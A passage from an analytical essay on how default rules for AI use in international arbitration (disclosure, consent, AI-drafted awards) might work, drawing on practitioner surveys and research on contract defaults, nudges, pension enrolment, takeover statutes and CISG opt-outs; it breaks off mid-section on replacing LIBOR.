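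The disclosure figures have no such cross-check, although the later interviews partly support them. White & Case and Queen Mary University of London report that interviewees overwhelmingly wanted to know whether AI had been used, how, and for which tasks, especially when arbitrators draft awards.

It is also unclear how much disclosure the 71% wanted from arbitrators. BCLP defined AI broadly enough to include speech recognition and text mining, so a literal duty to disclose AI use "for any purpose" would cover dictating an email, which few respondents can have had in mind.

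A smaller majority, 59%, agreed that arbitrators should use AI only with the parties' prior approval, and 24% disagreed. Some respondents evidently want arbitrators to disclose their use of AI but would not require them to get approval for it.

### Rules or guidance

In the BCLP survey, 63% of respondents wanted some regulation of AI in arbitration. Asked what form it should take, 39% favored soft-law guidelines and 26% favored arbitration rules that the parties can choose to adopt. Another 13% thought regulation unnecessary, and the remaining 22% preferred arbitration law, the rules of the legal profession or something else.

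None of the options described a default. "Rules that the parties can choose to adopt" sounds like an opt-in provision, but it also describes the whole ICC rulebook, which binds parties only because their contract names it. Someone who wanted an AI article in the standard rules and someone who wanted a separate, optional protocol could both have chosen it. The 2024 questionnaire doesn't settle the matter either, because the obstacle to AI that 38% picked, "lack of regulation or guidelines about use and disclosure of use", groups regulation with guidelines.

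Another BCLP finding is a problem for supporters of guidance, who would leave most decisions to the tribunal. On a scale of one to ten, 79% of respondents rated their confidence in arbitrators' technical ability to give directions on AI at five or below. Arbitrators were only slightly more confident, with 73% giving themselves five or below. They have had three years to learn since then, but respondents who doubt arbitrators' ability to write AI rules might reasonably want institutions to write some of them.

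A survey of practitioners, arbitrators and institutions by the ICC's task force on AI could fill this gap. According to CMS, it also covers their concerns. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. A useful question would be whether a disclosure duty should apply to parties who have said nothing about AI.

### The companies that pay

The sensor companies would sign the contract and pay the bill, but hardly anyone like them answered these questions. About 240 of the larger survey's 2,402 respondents were in-house lawyers. About 23% of all respondents, or roughly 550 people, accepted AI-drafted reasoning, so every in-house lawyer could have been among them. There is weak evidence that people outside the profession's core are more accepting. Among counsel, 85% objected to AI-drafted reasoning, as did 80% of arbitrators, compared with 77% of all respondents. The remaining respondents,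 including in-house lawyers, must therefore have objected less often on average.

Lawyers and arbitrators also have their own interests, and arbitrators who judge whether AI should write awards are judging a possible competitor. In the same survey, 24% of respondents expected AI to reduce the need for tribunal secretaries, and only 8% thought it would reduce the need for lawyers.

Two surveys reflect clients' views more closely. *International Dispute Resolution Survey* (Alexander, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questioned only users of arbitration (executives, in-house lawyers and outside counsel), leaving out arbitrators, academics and institutions. These users worried about data privacy and didn't fully trust AI output, but a significant number were open to using generative AI in arbitration. They were also less satisfied with arbitration's cost and speed than with its other aspects. Baker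 McKenzie's *The Future of International Arbitration* (2026) surveyed 600 senior legal and risk professionals in six major economies. Respondents ranked technology and data security as a top challenge for arbitration, followed by rising costs and delays.

A strict default on confidentiality would help with the first of those concerns with little added burden. Broad duties to disclose or seek consent could make the second one worse, because they give lawyers something new to argue about. One interviewee in the 2024 survey predicted "a new layer of procedure in which lawyers object about the use of AI". Lawyers bill their clients for such objections, so a poll of lawyers may overstate how much disclosure clients would pay for.

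Respondents to these surveys didn't have to give up anything to get the rules they said they wanted. In a real negotiation, the Korean buyer would get disclosure from the German supplier only by accepting the same duty, and might then want it less. Stated enthusiasm for AI has been a poor guide to actual use before. In Queen Mary's 2018 survey, 78% said that arbitration should use more AI, but 68% said they never or rarely used it.

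### Which rules have enough support

The samples are so lopsided that a bare majority does not justify a default. A reasonable standard is support from at least about two thirds of respondents, preferably in more than one survey, with no sign that the companies would disagree.

A default ban on arbitrators using AI to assess evidence or draft reasons comes closest to what arbitration users want. Section 9 of the New Zealand practice note contains roughly this ban. About three quarters of respondents opposed AI-drafted reasoning in two surveys that worded the question in opposite ways, and 69% in the larger survey opposed using AI to assess the evidence or the merits. The surveys don't show whether users think parties should be able to lift the ban, and some who object on principle would probably prefer a mandatory rule.

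Requiring arbitrators to disclose AI use also has enough support, if the duty covers work such as summarising evidence but not dictation or spell-checking. Requiring disclosure of AI use in expert reports has enough support too, though the evidence comes from one small survey from 2023. Requiring it in document production is borderline, with 65% support.

The sample disclosure rule for the sensor companies requires parties to disclose their use of AI "in preparing evidence and submissions". A majority favoured disclosure for both, but there was more support for evidence. Support for submissions was only 56% in 2023, and lawyers' use of AI for drafting has probably grown since. An institution that wanted support from about two thirds would therefore remove "and submissions".

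Nobody has asked people whether they want rules on confidentiality or on checking AI output. In 2023, 87.5% of BCLP's survey respondents were somewhat or very concerned about breaches of confidentiality, and 88% about invented output. These concerns don't show that respondents wanted rules, and one thought parties should simply use AI at their own risk and answer for the results. But hardly any company would want the opposite rules, so these defaults can be set without a survey.

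A rule requiring arbitrators to get consent for every use of AI does not reflect what most users want. It had 59% support in 2023, but by late 2024 majorities accepted AI for summaries and procedural drafting. An institution could still adopt the rule as a penalty default, but it would have to show that arbitrators actually ask for consent, which no opinion survey can establish.

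## Why people keep defaults: theory and experiments

A company that dislikes an AI rule in its arbitration clause may still keep it, because changing the rule costs money now and the rule matters only if a dispute breaks out. In a simple model, the parties to a contract leave a default when

p × g > c

Here p is the chance that the rule will matter, and g is the joint gain from a better rule, which is one party's gain minus any loss to the other. The cost of the change, c, includes noticing the rule, drafting a new term and getting the other side to agree.

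Suppose the sensor companies would together be $50,000 better off without a duty to disclose AI use, but only if they end up in arbitration, which has a 2% chance of happening. The expected gain from opting out is 2% × $50,000 = $1,000. If their lawyers would charge $1,500 to negotiate the clause, the companies keep the default, even though both would prefer another rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 contracts, companies with the same expected gain opted out because doing so cost them only $300. The sensor companies would also opt out if the chance of arbitration rose above 3% or the lawyers' charge fell below $1,000.

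Once a dispute begins, p is 1 and the expected gain is the full $50,000, but agreement gets harder because each side now knows whether the duty helps it. Suppose the supplier is relying on AI and would gain $80,000 from dropping the duty, while the buyer would lose $30,000 because the supplier's AI-assisted evidence would be harder to attack. The joint gain is still $50,000, and the supplier could pay the buyer $40,000 to agree. But the buyer would wonder why the supplier was so keen and might hold out for $75,000, and both would pay lawyers to argue about the price. If the buyer instead stood to lose $80,000, g would be zero and no price would leave both sides better off.

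The moment of signing also matters because, as Hoffman and Wilkinson-Ryan found, people take more care to protect themselves before a contract is final than afterwards.

Korobkin (1998), in *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation*, argues that the cost of bargaining is only one reason parties keep default terms. They may also want to avoid revealing something during the negotiation, or they may simply prefer the status quo.

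### What a request gives away

*On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow, 2006) argues that people keep defaults for fear that asking for a different term will send the wrong signal. 坂井 (Sakai, 2009) summarises the argument for Japanese labour lawyers in *任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響*. The argument starts from an example by the economist Kathryn Spier, in which an athlete wants guaranteed pay in case of injury. The athlete fears the risk more than the team does, so a slightly lower salary with a guarantee would suit both. But if few contracts contain the guarantee, an athlete who asks for it looks injury-prone. The team then demands too large a pay cut, and the athlete, expecting this, never asks.

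Ben-Shahar and Pottow consider the reverse case, in which every contract contains the guarantee and a player offers to give it up. The team might conclude that the player is unusually healthy, but it might also suspect that the player does not intend to try very hard. They argue that an unusual proposal from a stranger makes people uneasy even when it looks favourable, because people prefer risks they can estimate to risks they can't.

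A supplier that asks to delete a duty to disclose AI use would have the same problem, since the buyer may assume that the supplier has something to hide. Offering a stricter duty than the default might raise nearly as much suspicion, because the buyer's lawyers would look for a hidden disadvantage.

The argument also implies a feedback loop, in which requests to opt out of a default look less suspicious as more people make them. This is a problem for penalty defaults, which work only if someone asks to change them. Ben-Shahar and Pottow thought that a heavy enough penalty would overcome the reluctance to ask, and that each opt-out would then make the next one easier. If rules barred arbitrators from using AI without consent, requests for consent would probably look odd at first and become routine as more were made.

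Eric Posner denied that contract law contains any penalty defaults, and Ian Ayres defended the idea against him in the same symposium issue of the *Florida State University Law Review* (volume 33, number 3).

There is little evidence for the signalling theory. Ben-Shahar and Pottow compared California and Virginia, where employers can by default dismiss workers without cause but courts interpret employment contracts differently. If California's approach were efficient, employers there should have less reason to contract out of it. Ben-Shahar and Pottow found no difference in how often employers in the two states did so, and concluded that the default was sticky. 坂井 (Sakai) doubts that such limited data can settle the matter and values the article more for its theory. Equal rates could also mean that employers in both states paid little attention to the law.

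### Korobkin's parcel experiments

Korobkin tested the preference for the status quo directly. Law students who had completed a contracts course played the attorney for NextDay, a parcel company negotiating with a catalogue seller called Gifts, Inc. Each student read a scenario and put a price on one contract term. The scenarios differed only in whether that term was the legal default.

In one scenario about late parcels, NextDay wanted to pay only for foreseeable losses, as in *Hadley v Baxendale*, while Gifts, Inc. wanted it to pay for all losses. When limited liability was the default, 26 students said on average that NextDay should demand at least $6.96 a parcel to give it up. When full liability was the default, another 28 students said on average that NextDay should pay at most $4.46 a parcel to limit its liability. The students valued the same protection 56% more when NextDay already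 had it. Drafting costs cannot explain the gap, because the scenario supplied the wording of both terms, and secrecy cannot explain it either, because each company already knew what the other wanted.

A gap of this size can decide which liability rule the companies end up with. Suppose full liability is worth $5.50 a parcel to Gifts, Inc. If limited liability is the default, NextDay asks for $6.96 to accept full liability, and Gifts, Inc. won't pay it. If full liability is the default, NextDay offers $4.46 to limit its liability, and Gifts, Inc. turns it down. In both cases, the companies keep the default.

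The other scenario concerned an excuse that would free NextDay from its obligations if an unforeseen event made delivery impracticable. Korobkin ran it in three versions, with 18 to 25 students in each group.

| What students learned about the default | Value of the excuse when it was the default | Value when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | $188,000 | $56,000 |
| A recent law had just reversed the default | $139,000 | $31,000 |
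| Most shipping contracts depart from the default | $63,000 | $20,000 |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large answers. Korobkin designed the two extra versions to test a more rational explanation, that people like defaults because a widely used term comes with court rulings and lawyers who know it. On that theory, students should have preferred the old default in the second version and the industry's usual term in the third. Instead they favoured whichever term would apply if nobody did anything. The second version suggests that a new default attracts people immediately, even without a long tradition behind it, which could give an arbitral institution some encouragement.

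A private form can influence people's preferences in the same way as a legal default. When the students heard that the two companies were working from a trade association's form, they valued limited liability at $7.24 a parcel if the form contained it and $4.08 if it did not, although the legal default was the opposite of the form's term in both cases. A term on AI in the first draft of a contract might therefore be as hard to change as one in the ICC's rules.

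Korobkin attributes this inertia to regret. People blame themselves more for a bad result they caused than for one they merely allowed, so they prefer to do nothing. In a further test, the preference disappeared once the students knew how each choice would turn out. Few companies can predict how a tribunal or court will treat AI use in several years, so fear of regret should be strong here.

People may also keep a default because they read it as advice. A small exporter that knows nothing about AI in arbitration could reasonably assume that an institution with hundreds of cases a year chose its rule for good reasons. This probably doesn't explain why Korobkin's students in the third version kept preferring a default that most of the industry had rejected. But it could matter a good deal in real arbitration, which gives institutions a reason to be careful. The advice is worth less if the institution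 sells an AI service that the default favours.

### How large the effect is

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts two classic results. In an experiment on organ donation, 82% of participants agreed to donate when that was the default and 42% when it was not. At one American employer, 86% of new employees joined the retirement plan when the firm enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

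The donation experiment had a third group, which had to choose without a default, and 79% of that group agreed to donate. So the default of not donating kept many people from a choice they would have made if asked. An institution could do the same by printing a standard clause with two AI options and neither preselected. But the sensor companies left the existing blanks empty, so the institution would still need a rule for contracts in which the parties choose neither option.

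*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), roughly the difference between 37% and 63% of people choosing an option. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a plainer account of the same work in Behavioral Scientist, puts the average advantage of the preselected option at 27 percent. The effect varied a great deal from study to study.

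Published studies may exaggerate such effects, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. In 2022, researchers publicly disputed how much this bias had inflated the measured effects of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for missing failures and found an average of 0.04.

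The evidence for defaults holds up better under this correction than the evidence for most nudges, but it still weakens. Defaults belong to a category called "structure", whose average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for that category was about as consistent with no average effect as with a real one. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. For nudges that only give people information, the corrected average was zero in both analyses.

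Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found average effects near zero in the same data, between −0.01 and 0.08 depending on the method. They named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they cited the 2019 meta-analysis for it, so this is not separate evidence.

The average effect of nudges is still disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The corrected averages are near zero partly because the statistical models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically, which implies many unpublished negative results. Using only the positive results and adjusting for selection, the paper estimates an average effect of 0.37 (interval 0.14 to 0.60). This is a fair reply to the claim that nudges never work, but it is less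 useful to an institution, which can't know in advance whether its own rule will work.

Any average over this collection may also mean little. One of the results comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more when they were served larger portions. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different things. For AI rules, the safest conclusion is that defaults often change what people choose, but a general average can't be used to predict by how much.

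### What happens to pension savers later

Most experiments measure a choice once, soon after the default takes effect. Data from retirement plans cover a longer period and show the effect fading. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel. Automatic enrolment raised participation and contributions after 12 months, as earlier research had found, but the gains had shrunk by 36 months and the average increase in savings was modest. A cost of about $250 for changing one's contribution was enough to explain the pattern.

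*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as the early studies did, would suggest that savings rose by 2.6% of income, but the full estimate was 0.6%.

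Part of the shortfall comes from people who changed jobs, lost employer contributions they had not yet earned, and cashed out their accounts. None of that has an equivalent in arbitration. But many employees also refused the automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Acceptance varied by plan, and was 60% or more in those run by the fund company Vanguard.

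The other cause, which does carry over to AI rules, is that employees who had not been enrolled by default started saving on their own, closing much of the gap. If one institution made disclosure of AI use a default and a rival did not, the rival's tribunals might order disclosure case by case until the two sets of cases looked much alike. Counting the parties that keep the default would then overstate its effect, because many of them would have had to disclose anyway.

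People are also more likely to leave a default that is far from what they want. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies a plan with an unusually high default rate. After a year, 25% of employees were still at the default, compared with about half in plans with lower rates. Most parties would probably opt out of a default ban on all AI use in arbitration for the same reason.

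The best clue to why savers keep defaults comes from an experiment in Afghanistan. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees to different versions of a salary-linked savings account. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar saved. They traced the effect mainly to the mental effort of comparing savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to put off effort today even when the later benefit is larger.

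### When someone wants people to leave

All these savers had an employer that was content to let them keep the default, whereas American banks wanted their customers to opt out of one. In 2010 the Federal Reserve stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to overdraft cover, so the default became no cover and no fee. Banks earned a great deal from the fees, so they set about getting customers to agree.

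Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, calls such defaults "slippery". In a shorter version of the argument, published under the same title on Credit Slips (2013), Willis writes that banks made it more of a nuisance to stay in the default than to leave it. The people who leave may also be those the default would have helped most, who in the case of overdrafts are customers who often run short of money. Willis concludes that a protective default is unlikely to work against firms with the motive and the means to move people out of it, unless substantive regulation backs it up. Online services that want customers' data for AI training are in much the same position as the banks.

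Two well-advised companies that can stand up to each other may still find it hard to refuse the arbitrator. Suppose the rules forbid the tribunal from using AI to assess evidence unless both parties agree. An arbitrator on a fixed fee puts a consent paragraph into the draft of the first procedural order and asks for comments within a week. Neither side wants to begin the case by annoying the person who will decide it, so both agree.

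The default has worked as a penalty default, because the arbitrator had to reveal the plan, but it has done very little to protect against machine-made findings. To improve that protection, an institution could have its secretariat collect the answers and tell the tribunal only whether both sides had agreed, so that nobody on the tribunal knew who refused.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue that the effort of learning what a default does may also make it slippery, or easy to leave, because some people opt out without finding out what they are giving up. For example, a loosely worded phrase in a contract can waive a disclosure duty without the person the duty protects noticing.

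### How the form of opt-out changes the result

Ian Ayres, who named altering rules in *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), points out that a default can have several altering rules, one for each alternative to the default. An institution might let parties strengthen a disclosure duty with one sentence but require a signed document to remove it.

Ayres weighs the benefit of making it easy to opt out against the risk of error, since the easier it is, the more people will opt out by accident or without understanding the result. Software designers make the same trade-off when they add a box asking whether the user really wants to delete a file. The table applies his main types to a default ban on AI-drafted reasons, with invented examples.

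| Type of altering rule | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity-requiring | An unmistakable statement of intent | The clause must name the article it excludes |
| Password | Set words | Only the phrase "AI-drafted reasons permitted" counts |
| Thought-requiring | Some sign that the parties considered the choice | The parties must list the issues on which AI may draft reasons |
| Train-and-test | Proof that the parties understand the consequences | An officer of each company reads an explanation and answers questions on it |
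| Impeding | A deliberate extra burden | The parties must sign a separate agreement after the dispute begins |

In the opt-out model, the altering rule determines part of c, the cost of opting out. The sensor companies expect to gain $1,000 from leaving the disclosure duty. If they could leave by ticking a box in the standard clause, at a cost of $50 in lawyers' time, they would do so. If they had to negotiate a separate document for $3,000, they would stay unless the chance of a dispute rose above 6%. Two editions of an institution's rulebook could therefore contain identical default rules on AI but lead to very different opt-out rates if their opt-out procedures differed.

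A checkbox also makes a request for an exception less suspicious. A supplier that drafts its own exception has to explain itself, but one that ticks one of two printed options seems to be filling in a form. Requiring opt-outs to be clearly worded would stop a loose phrase from removing a default by accident, and would create almost no extra work for companies that know what they want. It would not affect the arbitrator's consent paragraph, which is already clear.

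### Lawyers who advise firms

Almost everyone in these studies chose alone and for themselves. An arbitral opt-out normally needs a second signature, which should make the default stickier, but a company with a legal department can look up a rule that an employee would never read. Schwartz and Scott likewise distinguish the legal defaults that fill gaps in contracts from terms that one party supplies, such as enrolment in an employer's pension plan. The average effects from the meta-analyses and the 40-point effect in Afghanistan are therefore no guide to how many firms would keep an AI rule.

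Present bias is probably weaker in a firm with a legal budget than in a household, though a lawyer rushing to close a deal may well skip the arbitration clause. The model itself transfers best to firms, since they calculate costs and mostly expect not to end up in arbitration. Signalling should matter more to firms than to savers, because a firm that opts out may make the other party suspicious, a risk savers don't face when they leave a pension plan.

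Korobkin's students are the closest match because they advised a hypothetical client on a commercial contract, but they had no fee or reputation at stake. Korobkin acknowledges that practising lawyers may better understand the benefits of common terms.

Experience may not make lawyers quicker to leave a default. Korobkin cites the corporate law scholars Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner, who observed that lawyers are less likely to be criticized or sued when a common term goes wrong than when an unusual one does. A lawyer who replaced a default AI rule would take much of the blame if the new rule failed, while the client would get most of the gain if it worked better.

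## What firms do when they can opt out

Public companies have legal departments, and drafting a clause costs them very little compared with the sums they deal in. If people kept defaults only because of the small costs of opting out, these companies should opt out of every default that doesn't suit them. American takeover law offers a test, because some states apply much the same rule by default, some apply it only to companies that opt in, and some don't have it.

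### Fair price rules in Georgia and elsewhere

A fair price rule is meant to stop takeover bids that offer a high price for just enough shares to win control and a lower price for the rest. Shareholders hurry to accept such bids so they aren't left with the low price. Under Connecticut's rule, a bidder who does not pay a fair price for every share needs approval from the target's board, holders of 80% of all shares, and holders of two thirds of the shares the bidder doesn't own. The rule also helps managers, who may lose their jobs after a takeover.

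In many states, the fair price rule is a default that companies can opt out of. In Georgia, it applies only to companies that opt in. Delaware and several other states have no fair price statute, but a company there can write the same protection into its charter.

Listokin's *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do?* (2009) compares companies in these three positions. Ayres's *Menus Matter* (2006) gives figures from an early draft of that study. In Georgia, 57% of companies had opted in, compared with 20% in states that had the same default but no printed option. A company that went public in Georgia after the statute passed was 37 percentage points less likely to have the protection than a similar company in an opt-out state. Adding 37 to 57 suggests that about 94% of companies in the opt-out states were protected, but this is a rough estimate because the two figures may not cover the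 same companies.

The gap between Georgia and the states with no statute is smaller in the published article, at 40% versus 28% according to *The Case Against Statutory Menus in Corporate Law* (Häusermann 2012). These figures come from a method that accounts for both observable and unobservable differences between companies. Accounting only for observable differences gave a larger gap.

Both versions contradict the legal scholar Bernard Black, who suggested in 1990 that state corporate law was trivial because companies could contract around most of it. But companies choose where to incorporate, and managers who fear a takeover may prefer a state whose law already protects them, which would make the default look more powerful than it is. The statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. The evidence on printed options also comes from a single state.

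It is also unclear why printing the option in a statute helped. Listokin says it saves drafting and negotiation, while Ayres thinks it makes the choice look more acceptable. Häusermann points out that the study was not designed to settle this and offers a third explanation: courts examine takeover defences closely, so a company may want a statute's assurance that its own is legal. That explanation would also apply to AI rules. Two companies that want an arbitrator to draft reasons with AI may worry about whether the award will be valid. A printed option in the rules would at least show that the institution expected the award to stand up, although the courts could still disagree.

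Listokin's other main finding is that companies were considerably less likely to change defaults that favoured managers than defaults that favoured investors. Drafting costs should be about the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that managers have a large say in which changes a company proposes and little reason to propose giving up their own protection. Lawyers who draft arbitration clauses are in a similar position. They would probably keep a default that let them use AI without telling anyone, and examine much more closely one that gave them a new duty.

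Some companies may not have opted out because the rule made little difference to them. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, found little evidence that state takeover statutes have a consistent effect. Practitioners had long argued that the statutes became redundant once courts accepted the "poison pill", a defence that lets a board dilute a hostile bidder's stake. Hansmann (2006), in *Corporation and Contract*, observes that public companies also rarely depart from the standard terms of state corporation law, even though they are almost completely free to do so.

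### The treaty that lawyers strike out

Well-advised firms do opt out of the default rules in the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods. These rules cover the formation of sales contracts, breach and damages, and normally apply when the buyer and seller have their places of business in different countries that have ratified the convention. Article 6 lets the buyer and seller exclude it. Germany and Korea have both ratified the convention, so it governs the sensor contract unless the two companies opted out.

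Coyle (2016), in *The Role of the CISG in U.S. Contract Practice*, searched the contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator up to the end of 2014. Of the 5,092 different contracts that mentioned the convention, 5,028 (99%) excluded it. Only 61 coherently chose to apply it, and 19 of those were between two foreign companies.

As Coyle acknowledges, the sample behind the 99% could not include contracts that never mention the convention. The default survives in those contracts, so the 99% doesn't measure how many firms opt out. A second, smaller search gives a better measure. Coyle collected 248 international supply agreements filed between 2011 and 2015, whether or not they mentioned the convention. Of these, 49 excluded it and one chose it. Another 44 chose the law of an American state without mentioning the convention, so it would probably have applied. The rest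 mostly chose foreign law, involved a country that had not ratified the convention, or were repeats and amendments. These counts suggest that the opt-out rate among American firms is nearer to half than to 99%. Even half may be a little high, since some of the 49 may have excluded a treaty that would not have applied anyway.

Surveys of lawyers point to a similar range. Coyle collects the main ones.

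| Where and when | Lawyers who opt out or advise it |
|---|---|
| United States, three surveys, 2004–2007 | 55% to 71% typically |
| Germany, two surveys, 2004 | 45% to 73% usually |
| Austria, 2007 | 55% typically |
| Switzerland, 2008 | 62% at least some of the time |
| China, 2007 | 37% typically |
| Worldwide, 2009 | 13% always, 32% sometimes |

The lowest American figure comes from Fitzgerald, in *The International Contracting Practices Survey Project*. The samples are small. One research team heard from 27 lawyers in China, 33 in Germany and 50 in the United States, and the worldwide survey included only 85 Americans among its 640 usable responses. Lawyers who had never heard of the convention were also less likely to reply. Schroeter (2014) complained that people who call exclusion "routine" typically offer no evidence, which was fair at the time. Coyle's contracts have since provided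 some, though Transnational Litigation Blog's *Rewarding Ignorance of the CISG* objects that they show the habits of companies in only one country.

### Opting out by habit

The contracts suggest that firms often exclude the convention without comparing it with national law, so a high opt-out rate does not show that they considered and rejected it. About 69% of the American contracts from 2009 to 2014 that excluded the convention had no need to. The convention covers only international sales of goods, yet two Californian companies excluded it from a patent licence, and a Tennessee buyer and an Iowa seller excluded it from a purchase of biodiesel. Their lawyers had evidently copied the sentence from an earlier contract.

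Copying a needless exclusion does no harm, but these firms were following the default in their own templates, which had replaced the treaty's default years earlier. Coyle wrote to companies that had once chosen the convention (the CISG), hoping to learn what they liked about it. All seven that answered his questions said they now normally excluded it. One Swiss company could only assume the choice had come up in negotiation, and its American counterpart could not remember the reason either. A lawyer for semiconductor companies told Coyle that "everyone is spooked by the CISG".

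Companies sometimes have good reasons to exclude the convention. American lawyers know their own sales code and have more court rulings on it than on the convention, and some scholars think the code better fits what American parties want. A company may also insist on its national law because the other side's lawyers don't know it. In China, familiarity seems to make companies more likely to choose the convention. Thirteen of the 19 contracts in which two foreign companies chose the convention involved a Chinese solar company, and China had drawn on the convention when it revised its contract law in 1999.

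The firms that stayed in the default had not thought about it much either. Coyle wrote to the companies behind the 44 contracts that chose an American state's law and did not mention the convention. Seven gave a real answer, and none of them had meant to choose the convention. The general counsel of a manufacturer, who had intended Florida law to apply, said, "We had no clue." Most American courts treat the convention as part of every state's law because it is a ratified federal treaty, so naming Florida is not enough to exclude it. These companies didn't know that the altering rule in effect requires the parties to mention the convention or otherwise make the exclusion plain.

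Firms could fail to opt out of an AI default in the same way. Suppose an institution's rules ban arbitrators from using AI to assess evidence unless the parties exclude that article by name. Two companies write into their contract that Ciarb's guideline will govern all use of AI, and believe this replaces the institution's rule. The ban may still apply because the contract doesn't name the article. An institution could avoid this by printing the exact wording needed to exclude the article beside its standard arbitration clause.

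Cuniberti's *Is the CISG benefiting anybody?* (2006) examined 181 cases in which the convention applied and found that most of the parties were legally unsophisticated. Reported cases are not a random sample of contracts, but Coyle reached a similar view of American litigation. If large firms opt out of an AI rule in their templates, it will mainly govern small firms. That would be welcome if the rule protects them, but much less so if it is a burden that better-advised firms have learned to avoid.

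### Why the common term has an advantage

Firms also gain from using the same contract terms as other firms. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, divide these gains into learning benefits and network benefits. Learning benefits come from a term's past use, since someone has already drafted it and found its worst mistakes, and courts may have ruled on what it means. Network benefits come from others using the term now and in the future, since new rulings on their contracts will also clarify the firm's own, and lawyers and investors have a reason to keep up with the term.

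Investors, for example, have to work out how a term affects a bond's value. In a passage that Common Paper quotes, Kahan and Klausner explain that investors can spread the cost of this work "over many investments" when the term is common. The same is true of legal fees. If a lawyer spends 20 hours at $500 an hour learning how an AI clause works, the total of $10,000 comes to $50 per contract when 200 contracts use the same wording, but a single contract bears all of it when no others do.

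Losing these benefits is another reason not to opt out. A company might keep a mediocre AI rule because arbitrators understand it and courts have ruled on it. Unlike a fear of blame, this is a sensible reason to stay, so a low opt-out rate does not prove that firms are making a mistake.

But firms get these network benefits from whichever term is common, which may not be the legal default. In the United States, the state sales codes have more court rulings and more lawyers trained in them, which gives firms a reason to opt out of the UN sales convention. A new AI rule starts with no rulings. If the largest law firms exclude it in its first year, the exclusion becomes the familiar term, and later improvements to the rule may not bring them back. Because drafters can revise the rule, they might underestimate how much the first version matters.

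### The bond clause that nobody fixed

Learning benefits depend on lawyers correcting a standard term when it goes wrong, but lawyers did not do this with a clause found in many government bonds. The *pari passu* clause (Latin for "with equal step") ranks a bond equally with the country's other debts. It was never clear whether this meant only equal legal rank or also that the country had to pay all its creditors proportionally whenever it paid any of them.

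In 2000 a Belgian court accepted the second meaning in a case brought by a fund that held defaulted Peruvian debt. Peru could not pay its other bondholders without paying the fund as well, and it settled. The ruling gave strong leverage to any creditor who refused a debt restructuring, which made restructuring harder for everyone else.

The obvious response was to add a sentence to new bonds saying that the clause concerned only rank. Gulati and Scott (2013), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, found that the vast majority of later contracts barely tried to clarify the wording, although neither side of the market had wanted the Belgian result. The riskier wording had been spreading. According to Credit Slips' *Argentina’s (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012), nearly half of the bonds issued in the 2000s had language that worked like Argentina's, which arguably implied a duty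 of equal payment. By then a fund was using that language against Argentina in New York.

These were billion-dollar contracts, and the lawyers were among the best paid in the world. Gulati and Scott drew on more than two hundred interviews to find out what had gone wrong. According to Jotwell's review of their book, most of the drafters had copied the clause from the last deal and could not coherently explain where it originated or what it was for.

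Some caution about changing the clause may have been rational. The Belgian ruling was one decision from a country whose law rarely governs such bonds, and many lawyers thought it was wrong. A government that rewrote the clause might also have seemed to admit that its older bonds had the costly meaning. These reasons better explain a delay in changing the clause than a decade of copying it.

Another reason is that drafters rarely see how the clause works in practice. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in *Learning in Standard Form Contracts*, argue that sellers are more likely to revise terms when they can learn what those terms cost. A seller who offers a warranty hears from customers whose products break, but a lawyer who drafts a country's bond hears about the *pari passu* clause only if the country defaults and someone sues, perhaps twenty years later. Terms on AI in an arbitration clause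 have the same weakness, because the lawyers who close the deal are seldom the ones who argue the case. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024), in *Contractual Landmines*, describe how a party can later use a flaw in a contract as leverage.

Bond terms can change when a prominent issuer goes first. In February 2003 Mexico issued $1 billion of bonds with a collective action clause, which lets a large majority of bondholders change the payment terms for everyone. The usual terms in New York had required every holder to agree. Gelpern and Gulati (2006), in *Public Symbol in Private Contract*, recount how finance ministers and major newspapers discussed the change and how other countries adopted similar clauses. Mexico took the risk of looking unusual, and later issuers could cite its example.

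### Replacing LIBOR

Firms that trade derivatives replaced a standard term far more thoroughly. A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. For decades, many derivatives used LIBOR, a rate based on what large banks said it would cost them to borrow from one another. Banks had manipulated it, and regulators decided to phase it out. Contracts with twenty years left would then refer to a rate that no longer existed.

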